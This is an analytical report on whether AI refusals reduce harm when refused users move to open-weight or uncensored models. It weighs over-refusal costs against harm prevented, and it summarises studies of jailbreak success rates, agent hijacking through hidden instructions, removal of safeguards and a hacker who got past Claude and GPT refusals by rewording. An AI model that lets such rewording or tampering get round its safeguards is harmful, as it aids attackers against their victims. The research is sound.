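A hosted provider can lose market share even as its customers use it more. Anthropic's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from about 32% in June to 29.8% in July, but total tokens grew by 59%, so Anthropic's own volume must have risen by nearly half. Google's share fell far enough that its volume shrank by about 29%. Only Google's figures suggest a net loss of work, and customers seem to have moved much of that work to get a lower price.

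Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people or tasks have moved to open-weight models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July for long agent tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5. If every K2.5 user had upgraded and sent the same number of requests, open-weight models' share of tokens would have risen with no new users.

Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June, but only roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the token share includes smaller customers. Still, a few heavy users probably account for much of the volume.

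Most heavy users use both open and closed models. Constellation Research cites Vercel data in which teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models. Switching takes one line of code, and in July three-quarters of teams with substantial traffic changed at least a tenth of their model mix. With so much routine switching, a few thousand moves caused by refusals would not be noticeable in the monthly totals.

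Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June cut off every user on the same day, but Vercel doesn't report what the affected teams used in the meantime. When the model returned on 1 July, its daily volume went back almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had never used it before. Vercel concludes that "the customers were different", though the original customers may all have returned. Fable 5 had been available for only four days in June, so if 100 teams had tried it then and all 100 came back, 900 newcomers in July would produce the same result.

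The suspension's effect on open-weight models is also hard to measure. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 through its API on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline, at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8. The model's daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Some of that growth could have come from Fable users who had lost access, but a cheap, capable new model would have attracted customers anyway.

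### On-premises, open-weight and less-guarded

Commentators often mistake any growth in open-weight tokens for a move away from guardrails because they treat these three groups as one. Vercel's token shares for June and July, for example, count only traffic to four Chinese laboratories that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. All of these tokens went to a model developer's service, which can filter and log requests as OpenAI's can, and none were processed on the customer's premises.

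The table compares four users, two of them invented and two based on earlier cases.

| User | On its own premises? | Open-weight? | Less guarded? | Where the user would be counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory that moves its own camera-inspection model from the cloud to a local server | Yes | No | Refusals don't arise | Cloudian's 79% |
| An app developer who sends requests through Vercel to DeepSeek's service | No | Yes | Perhaps weaker refusals, but DeepSeek can monitor use | Vercel's token share |
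| A hospital that runs gpt-oss-120b on its own server | Yes | Yes | No provider monitoring, but trained refusals remain | Neither |
| A penetration tester approved for GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | No | Weaker refusals, but OpenAI monitors use | Neither |

Cloudian's survey covered "AI workloads" of every kind, so the factory is a realistic example. Cloudian names manufacturing quality control and video surveillance among the uses that suit local hardware, and 37% of respondents already had AI in production that needed to run on-premises for speed. A company that moved such a system to avoid network delays would count towards the 79%, even though the move involved no language model or refusal.

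Companies can also get more confidentiality from an open-weight model without buying a server. Databricks, an American data company, hosts GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models for its customers, so a firm can use Chinese weights without sending its prompts to China. In November, Vercel (2026) introduced audits to catch hosting companies that read prompts for any purpose other than answering them. It also let customers exclude hosts headquartered in particular countries, which could help those worried about American disclosure orders.

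The displacement rate is the share of refused or deterred users who carry on with another model. Calculating it requires knowing how many users were refused or deterred, which none of these totals show. Vercel counts tokens, and Cloudian counts companies with local hardware.

### A survey question about refusals

Cloudian's published survey questions didn't cover refusals or which models companies ran. When it asked what would make companies more likely to install AI on-premises, respondents could choose up to two reasons from a short list. Better guarantees of privacy and sovereignty came first with 53%, then speed with 43% and cost with 40%. The list had no option for respondents whose security teams kept running into filters. The published summaries by NTT DATA, McKinsey, Deloitte and Andreessen Horowitz contain no findings on refusals either.

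A better survey would question the people who type the requests, since a chief information officer may never hear about a refused prompt. It could ask whether, in the past month, a model or filter had refused a legitimate work request, or whether they had held one back because they expected a refusal. Those who said yes would describe what they did the last time this happened, and the answers would have to distinguish rewording the request, accepting the provider's weaker fallback model, switching to another hosted model, switching to an open-weight model (and who ran it), doing the job without AI, and giving up. Finally, it would ask whether they would have stayed with the first model if it had agreed to help.

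Suppose 1,000 employees answered a survey, and 200 of them had been refused by a model or had held back a request. Of these 200, 70 eventually got an answer from the same model, 50 did the job without AI, 20 gave up, 50 switched to another hosted model, and 10 switched to an open-weight model on the company's own hardware. The displacement rate would be 30%, because 60 of the 200 switched models. Only 5% of the 200 would have moved to a self-hosted model, and the other 50 who switched would still be using a service that a provider could monitor. The open-weight share of the company's tokens could be 5% or 70% with the same survey answers, depending on which model it used for routine work.

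The last question matters because people often have several reasons to switch. If 20 of the 60 said they would have moved anyway, to save money or protect data, refusals would account for only 40 of the moves, and the rate would fall to 20%. People are not very good at judging what they would have done, so a careful researcher would report both rates.

Such a survey would cover only legitimate users, because someone planning a crime is unlikely to describe it honestly to a pollster. Gateways could supply better evidence about behaviour by recording how often users whose requests are blocked send a similar one to a different model within minutes. This would require comparing prompts, which customers with zero data retention might not allow, and it would miss anyone who switched to a model running on a laptop.

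## How much less guarded the alternatives are, and who uses them

In government and academic tests, the newest open-weight models refuse most openly malicious requests when users ask plainly, but simple tricks get many of the models to comply. Anyone who downloads one can also remove its refusals. It is much harder to tell how many attackers have done any of this, because providers have no record of what a criminal does with a model on their own machine.

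### How often open-weight models comply with harmful requests

One of the widest gaps appeared in a test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

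The American models CAISI tested included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so a developer can probably release a model's weights without making its refusals as weak as DeepSeek's. But CAISI's 8% figure covers the American models together and doesn't show how gpt-oss did by itself. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

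An independent test of a newer DeepSeek model had similar results. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every request made without a jailbreak, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The easiest took about 15 minutes and reused a prompt posted online for an earlier DeepSeek model. The team used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so any filters DeepSeek may have added outside the model did little to stop the jailbreaks.

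GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, did better in some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a downloaded copy of the model with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits and had no such purpose attached.

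GLM-5.2 is evidently more likely to refuse a stated bad intention than dangerous technical work, and an attacker can leave the intention out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums found its refusals easy to get around, for some requests just by claiming that they wanted to protect their own company. Saebo and colleagues also stated no criminal purpose in their requests, and open-weight models refused almost none of them.

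On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the answers were detailed, not whether they were correct, so the result shows weaker refusals but not how much the answers would help someone.

Honest users also lose some protection against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or document and an AI agent that reads it carries them out. In the 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions as agents running on the leading American models. A security team faces this risk when it feeds an intruder's files to its model. GLM-5.2 again did better. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, although tailored attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the American hosted models.

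In all these tests, the testers changed only their prompts. Someone with the weights can also change the model, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, tried tampering with 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

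Users can also jailbreak hosted models, as the UK AI Security Institute showed with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI can fix a jailbreak for every customer at once. Z.ai can't fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already have. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of open-weight models, found that attacks spread over several conversation turns succeeded up to 92.78% of the time. A provider that monitors whole conversations might notice such an attack, but if the model is self-hosted, only whoever runs it could.

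### How far behind they are at hacking

A model that readily agrees to help is less dangerous if it isn't very capable. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

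AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

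The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress in each.

Refusals barely affected AISI's work. V4-Pro occasionally turned down a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

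Two stronger open-weight models soon followed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, and AISI and CAISI published a joint test a week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The table combines the two institutes' results with Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3. Some of the institutes' results come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and Z.ai's score comes from the company's documentation, as reported in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). The exploit test, ExploitBench, gives models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code.

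| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Flaws turned into full control | Average steps in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Open | 54.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Leading American models (July) | Closed | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

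GLM-5.3's score more than doubled its predecessor's. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, scored 57.2% on the same benchmark. The set-ups weren't identical, since CAISI's gave GLM-5.2 about three points less than Z.ai's did. AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate of the gap whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. After about four months, an open-weight model seems to have nearly matched Mythos Preview on one skill, developing exploits.

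The Decoder suggests that guardrails on hosted models may have limited Kimi K3's skill at exploit work. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced attack requests, so a collection of its answers would contain few examples of exploit work. If the allegation is true, the filters also limited the help a refused user could find elsewhere. But developers can give a model these skills in other ways. Axios reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

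The testers switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability, but unvetted users get the models with those filters on. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards completed almost no requests for advanced security work. An unvetted user may therefore get more help developing exploits from an open-weight model that is several months behind than from the best hosted model. This applies to both attackers and defenders, though attackers are probably more willing to try jailbreaking the hosted model first.

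### GLM-5.3's two-week restriction

Open-weight developers differ in how they release their models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights because the model's hacking skills had advanced faster than the company expected. For the next two weeks, it tested and strengthened the safeguards while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

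Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3's weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, so penetration testers who weren't among Z.ai's partners can now use the model too. They need a lot of hardware, because the model takes at least 217 GB of memory. Its licence isn't the permissive MIT licence common among open models.

Two weeks is a short head start, but it may have helped defenders by giving projects time to fix flaws before attackers could download the model. According to Axios, Z.ai says its models have found over 2,400 vulnerabilities, more than 1,000 of which it rates critical or high. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

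Z.ai said it protects GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies once someone downloads the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the model after that.

An organisation that hosts the model on its own servers can restore similar protections by filtering prompts and answers, logging each user's requests, and limiting which employees have access. These measures would help against a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. They don't help when the attacker owns the server, because the attacker has no reason to install them.

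Many people who host their own models seem not to bother with safeguards. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied open-source language models on internet-connected machines for 293 days, according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. They found thousands of servers running such models outside the controls of the big AI platforms. Vicens reports for Reuters, in an article of the same title, that someone had removed the guardrails in hundreds of cases. The researchers warned that hackers could take over these machines and use them to write spam or phishing messages. A legitimate user who switches from a hosted model to a poorly secured one of their own could therefore give criminals free, unmonitored use of it.

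Developers can also make refusals harder to remove. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says carefully choosing training data can make a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. Even then, the resistance lasts at most a couple of hundred retraining steps, so it may stop a casual user but not a determined one.

### The supply of uncensored models

Most people who want an uncensored model can use one that others have already made. Removing refusals used to take time and expertise, but the process has become much more accessible and popular, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The best recent count of these models is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

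10a Labs searched Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise models with weakened safety behaviour, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and went through everything published by 15 prolific makers. This produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then classed 3,471 of them as originals, in which someone had deliberately weakened the model's safety behaviour, and 8,164 as repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. It rejected about 30% as false matches. The rest were either harmful training data or mixtures of several models.

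Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The totals also count Hugging Face pages rather than distinct models. The search did not cover other model-sharing sites or privately shared models.

Others repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, but one maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. 10a Labs argues that deleting an original achieves little because its copies remain, whereas changes at a few busy copying accounts would affect far more of the supply. One of those three accounts, which had published 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, but anyone who had already downloaded the copies could still use them or post them again.

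After a free tool automated the work in late 2025, makers went from publishing about 89 original models a month to about 338. But new applications had started to multiply several months earlier, when models became easier to install on a home computer. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to the people building applications than the number of models available.

Uncensored models aren't necessarily capable. About 41% of those 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a good laptop and far smaller than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Removing refusals also doesn't always fully work. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

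10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use these models and found 1,643. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of guardrails. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

The total includes applications that only recommend an uncensored model or use one by default. About 37% are general chatbots, and another 16% process documents, which is usually legal. Every application in the published results is labeled either malicious or ambiguous, so a harmless one would have counted as ambiguous. The definition of "malicious" also covers some content that is offensive but legal. But some of the ambiguous security tools may well belong to criminals.

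The figures are counts of applications, not users. GitHub users can mark projects they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars between them, an average of about seven each. Many are probably hobby projects that hardly anyone uses.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, including compressed copies. 10a Labs found about a third as many originals, but its originals and copies together total 11,635. The two totals are close largely by coincidence, because the studies covered different periods and used different definitions.

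Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that the French company Mistral released without moderation. Many of those downloads probably came from developers who wanted a starting point for their own models, so they are weak evidence of how many people want a model whose refusals someone has removed.

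Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and mapped how 17,104 models and their training data were related. A model derived from an uncensored one, or trained on harmful data, was likely to be uncensored too. They then tested a random sample of 84 models they had identified, and all were uncensored. This suggests that fewer than about 4% of the full list are mistakes, but it doesn't show how many uncensored models they missed.

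Both studies found many applications for erotic stories and role-play. Some of this content is criminal, such as sexual material involving children, but much of it is legal in many countries. People who want legal adult fiction may well have left a hosted model because it refused them. This group, distinct from security professionals and attackers, could account for a good share of the demand.

Some people also use uncensored models without hosting them. Venice.ai, which sells access to mainstream and uncensored models, paid the maker of a popular family of uncensored models to produce one for its service. Its customers avoid refusals, but their prompts still go to a company's servers.

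### What malicious users have done

An attacker whose request is refused can try to get around the refusal, switch to another model, or continue without AI. The published evidence is strongest for attackers who keep using hosted models, partly because providers can see their activity.

In early 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its hosted Gemini models, mostly as a research assistant. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Axios reports that criminals also buy jailbreak prompts, stolen API keys and AI tools designed for crime. Some of them are evidently willing to pay for access to hosted models.

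These reports can't show what share of attackers use hosted models, because each provider reports only the misuse it finds on its own service, and nobody reports misuse of models run on private machines. The reports might look much the same even if most attackers had already switched to running their own models, since they would cover only the attackers who stayed.

Some attackers appear to use open-weight models. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers were sharing tips on it in Russian-language forums. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now download the model and build their own versions of the criminal AI tools they used to buy. Lin and colleagues had already found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, some with detailed instructions for building such tools.

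However, forum discussion doesn't show that an attack took place, and 32 listings is a small number. Some of the hackers discussing GLM-5.2 were also looking for prompts that would get past its refusals, which they wouldn't need with an uncensored copy. They may have been using the model through Z.ai or another hosting company, which could in principle log their requests and cut them off.

In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This is closer to direct evidence, but it doesn't show which kind of model the attackers used, because open-source agent software can send requests to a hosted model as easily as to a local one.

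The clearest case of criminals preferring open models is the production of child sexual abuse images. Casper says these offenders favour open-source models because they can run them offline, where there is little chance of moderation. They might choose an open model even if no hosted one had ever refused them, so not all of this use is displacement from hosted models.

Nobody seems to have published a case of an attacker switching to an open-weight model after a hosted service refused a request or banned them. Evidence about attackers who gave up is even scarcer, because they leave no activity for threat reports to describe. Malicious users can use either kind of model, and some use each, but we don't know how many switched because of a refusal.

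It also isn't clear how much AI has helped attackers. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks weren't very good. He said attackers would like to work on a much larger scale, but most lack the skill to do it with AI. If so, a less skilled attacker may gain little from switching to an open-weight model, even one that never refuses.

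Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin was more worried, telling Axios that GLM-5.2 could help intruders move through a network and combine exploits as an elite human attacker would. But in AISI's test, GLM-5.2 stalled on average about a third of the way through an undefended network, which suggests that Lanham overstated its abilities.

Baker's point may not hold for long. Kimi K3 completed the same attack from start to finish in one of ten tries, and GLM-5.3 has since done far better at developing exploits. An attacker who can leave the planning to such an agent needs less skill, and can keep retrying after failures if each attempt costs little.

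## Whether refusals still reduce harm when displaced users are counted

Nobody has directly measured whether refusals still reduce harm once some users have moved elsewhere, because nobody has counted how many attackers give up when a model refuses them. But a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. It also shows that several popular arguments for and against refusals leave out a quantity that could reverse their conclusions.

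### Harm prevented and harm caused

Suppose a hosted model refuses a batch of requests, of which B are malicious and L are legitimate. By refusing the malicious ones, it prevents this much harm:

B × h × (1 − d × k)

Here h is the average harm a malicious request would cause if the hosted model answered it. The malicious displacement rate, d, is the share of these requests that people take to another model. The ratio k is the harm done with the substitute divided by the harm the hosted model's answer would have caused. If k is 0.6, an attacker who switches does 60% as much damage.

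Refusing the legitimate requests costs this much:

L × [(1 − e) × v + e × s]

The legitimate displacement rate is e. A user who gives up loses v, the value of the answer. A user who switches models bears s, which covers the time and money spent switching, any loss of quality, and any added risk, such as that from a badly secured server.

In an invented example, a model refuses 100 malicious requests and 9,900 legitimate ones. Each malicious request would have caused 1,000 units of harm. Half of the attackers switch to another model (d = 0.5), where they do 60% as much harm (k = 0.6). Among legitimate users, 30% switch and lose 4 units each, and the rest give up and lose 10. The refusals prevent 100 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.3) = 70,000 units of harm, which is 70% of what the attackers would have done. But legitimate users lose 9,900 × (7 + 1.2) = 81,180 units, so the refusals do more harm than good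 overall.

The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Cost to legitimate users | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | 81,180 | −11,180 |
| Only 20% of attackers switch | 88,000 | 81,180 | +6,820 |
| All attackers switch | 40,000 | 81,180 | −41,180 |
| All attackers switch, and the substitute is just as harmful | 0 | 81,180 | −81,180 |
| Each malicious request would cause ten times the harm | 700,000 | 81,180 | +618,820 |
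| 60% of legitimate users switch | 70,000 | 63,360 | +6,640 |
| Vetting exempts 2,000 legitimate requests | 70,000 | 64,780 | +5,220 |

Even if every attacker switches, the refusals still prevent 40% of the harm, because the substitute is less useful to them. Among malicious users, displacement cancels the whole benefit only if d × k reaches 1. Since d can't be more than 1, critics who say that attackers will just use something else would also have to show that the substitute is at least as harmful as the hosted model. Open-weight models were still months behind the best hosted ones at hacking in the summer of 2026, which suggests that k was below 1 for the hardest attacks, though test scores don't convert directly into harm.

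By contrast, refusals do less damage to legitimate users when more of them switch to another model, as long as switching is less of a burden than giving up. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 and get its answers, so the refusals it received may have done fairly little harm. A small company that gave up would have lost more, but its loss would have gone unreported.

### When the averages mislead

A provider can keep some refusals and drop others. In the example, refusals prevent more harm than they cause only if there are fewer than about 85 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and the batch has 99. But the ratio of legitimate to malicious requests probably varies a lot between obvious attacks and borderline questions.

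Suppose the filter's core catches 80 of the 100 malicious requests and 1,900 legitimate ones, while a wide safety margin around it catches the other 20 and 8,000 legitimate ones. The core prevents 56,000 units of harm and causes 15,580, while the margin prevents 14,000 and causes 65,600. The filter as a whole causes more harm than it prevents, but the provider would do best to narrow it rather than remove it. Anthropic's wide margin around Fable 5 might have had a similar problem in cybersecurity, but there are no public figures for how many attackers it stopped.

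The average displacement rate can be just as misleading if the most dangerous attackers are also the most likely to switch. Suppose 10 of the 100 malicious requests come from skilled attackers and would cause 9,100 units of harm each, while the other 90 would cause 100 each. Average harm is still 1,000. If all 10 skilled attackers switch, and so do 40 of the others, the average displacement rate is still 50%, but the refusals prevent only 43,000 units of harm instead of 70,000. An estimate based on a survey in which half of all attackers gave up would overstate the benefit if most of those who gave up were unskilled.

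For biological weapons, h may be large enough to outweigh everything else. If a batch contains 9,999 legitimate requests and one malicious request that would cause a million units of harm, then with the same displacement, refusing the batch prevents 700,000 units of harm at a loss of about 82,000. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has a threshold for novel weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. When the potential harm is that large, a provider could reasonably refuse thousands of harmless questions to stop one attacker.

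Nobody can check such a large h against experience, and a big enough guess would justify almost any refusal. The guess should at least reflect how much the model's answer adds to what the person could already do. If a textbook gives the same answer, h is close to zero no matter how destructive the weapon is.

The calculation also leaves out refusals that protect the user, such as those about suicide or dangerous medical advice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the harm from bad answers on these topics increases with the number of people who use the model giving them. A provider can't excuse itself by saying that another chatbot gives the same advice, because most of its users would never have asked the other chatbot.

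### Users who leave for confidentiality

A hospital that moves patient records to its own server when no model has refused it belongs in neither formula. Looser refusals wouldn't have kept it with the provider. The move avoids exposing data to the provider, but the hospital loses the provider's monitoring and may expose the data in other ways.

Suppose 1,000 organisations move (these numbers are invented too). With a hosted model, each had a 1% chance a year of a data leak costing 50,000 units. On their own servers the chance is 0.6%, so together they save 200,000 units a year. But the provider's monitoring would have stopped two incidents a year among them, perhaps involving stolen passwords, that cost 40,000 each. Leaving hardware costs aside, the moves still save 120,000 a year. If the organisations secure their servers badly and the chance of a leak is 1.2%, the moves lose 180,000 a year.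 The result depends mainly on how well the organisations secure their servers.

Some users leave because of both refusals and data residency concerns. In the first example, 2,970 legitimate requests go to another model. If a third of these would have gone anyway to protect data, refusals didn't cause the loss from switching them, and the total loss from refusals falls from 81,180 to 77,220. This doesn't change the answer, because most of the loss comes from users who give up.

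An attacker may also want confidentiality, to hide from the provider. Someone who never tries a hosted model because they fear its logs sends no request that could be refused, so B does not include them, even though the threat of monitoring displaced them.

### How people respond to other online restrictions

The best measurements of displacement come from pornography websites rather than AI. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring these sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of these states, while its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

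Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it hadn't yet, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to 8 weeks after. The panel recorded where each device was based, so the researchers could still see visits by people using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

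Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on the restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs. About 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped. Of the time on restricted sites, 59% continued there, 21% moved and 21% stopped.

The people who moved mostly went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 other adult sites and found no meaningful shift to obscure ones. If AI users behave the same way, those who switch will mostly choose well-known models like GLM or DeepSeek rather than the thousands of little-used uncensored ones.

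An earlier study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), had only search data. It compared each state that passed a law with a weighted combination of other states. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Each percentage has a different starting point, so the similar fall and rise don't show that nearly everyone switched. People who use a VPN may also appear in the search data as living in another state.

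These results suggest that the calculation should also include users who get round a refusal by rewording the prompt or using a jailbreak, the closest equivalents of a VPN. When this is easy, refusals prevent less harm but also burden legitimate users less. Suppose 60% of refused users get their answer from the same model this way, 20% switch and 20% give up. In the earlier example, refusals would then prevent only 28,000 units of harm. If rewording burdens a legitimate user by 1 unit, the total burden falls to 33,660 units.

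The pornography study implies a displacement rate of about 0.2 among everyone who met a restriction, or about 0.5 among those who didn't get round it. That seems a reasonable starting range for e, since these were adults looking for something legal, much like a student or an analyst who gets a refusal. It is a weaker guide to d, because a criminal who expects to make money has more reason to persist.

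Police operations against malware suppliers provide some evidence of how criminals respond when they lose a service. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes Operation Endgame, an international effort that has been shutting down criminal services since 2024. Some soon returned, including Bumblebee, which installs other malware and reappeared about five months after its takedown, and the SystemBC malware, which reappeared within three months. Criminals also switched to competitors. Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords and other data, gained customers displaced by other takedowns until police disrupted it in November 2025.

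Uren cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around new tools. The operations also made criminals distrust one another and restrict whom they sold to. So d may be close to 1 for professional criminals, while the disruption lowers k. With k at 0.6, raising d from 0.2 to 1 cuts the harm prevented in the example from 88,000 to 40,000 units. As Uren describes them, Proofpoint's findings don't include a displacement rate.

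There is good reason to doubt that these figures carry over to AI models. One free video site is a near-perfect substitute for another, while a large open-weight model needs expensive hardware or an account with a hosting company. Pornhub blocked people entirely, whereas a hosted model may refuse one request and answer the next ten, so people who would need another model for only a small part of their work may not bother to switch. But a company that already uses a gateway can change models with one line of code, which is easier than installing a VPN.

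The study is limited because it measured hours rather than people and didn't capture private browsing. About 87% of the devices were desktops, although most pornography viewing happens on phones. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from continued visits. Their most useful finding for AI may be that the restrictions cut total viewing by about a tenth even though alternatives were free and one click away.

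### The case for wider access

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions handicap defenders, who far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI, so defenders have more to gain from it. In the calculation, his argument means that L and v are large and h is small.

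Saxe also thinks k could be above 1. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their refusals and train them further for hacking. Attackers are also unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse. Saxe therefore wants hosted models to offer everyone their full cybersecurity abilities, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse.

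Refusals prevent less harm when the provider can monitor the requests it answers. Suppose the provider answers every request but stops half of the resulting attacks before they do damage. Answering 100 malicious requests would then cause 50,000 units of harm instead of 100,000. Refusing them would still leave 30,000, because half the attackers would switch to an unmonitored model and do 60% of the damage. Refusals would therefore prevent 20,000 units of harm instead of 70,000. If monitoring stopped 70% of attacks, refusing would make no difference. If it stopped more, refusals would increase the harm by moving attackers to a model where nobody monitors them, even if that model is weaker.

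Saxe's argument therefore depends on monitoring that works, and one case Uren reports casts doubt on that. The research group OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got help after using milder wording and stressing that the work was authorised. This is worrying for refusals as well as monitoring. Both models date from late 2025, and newer filters might have done better, but they would also have stopped more legitimate testers who write the same things.

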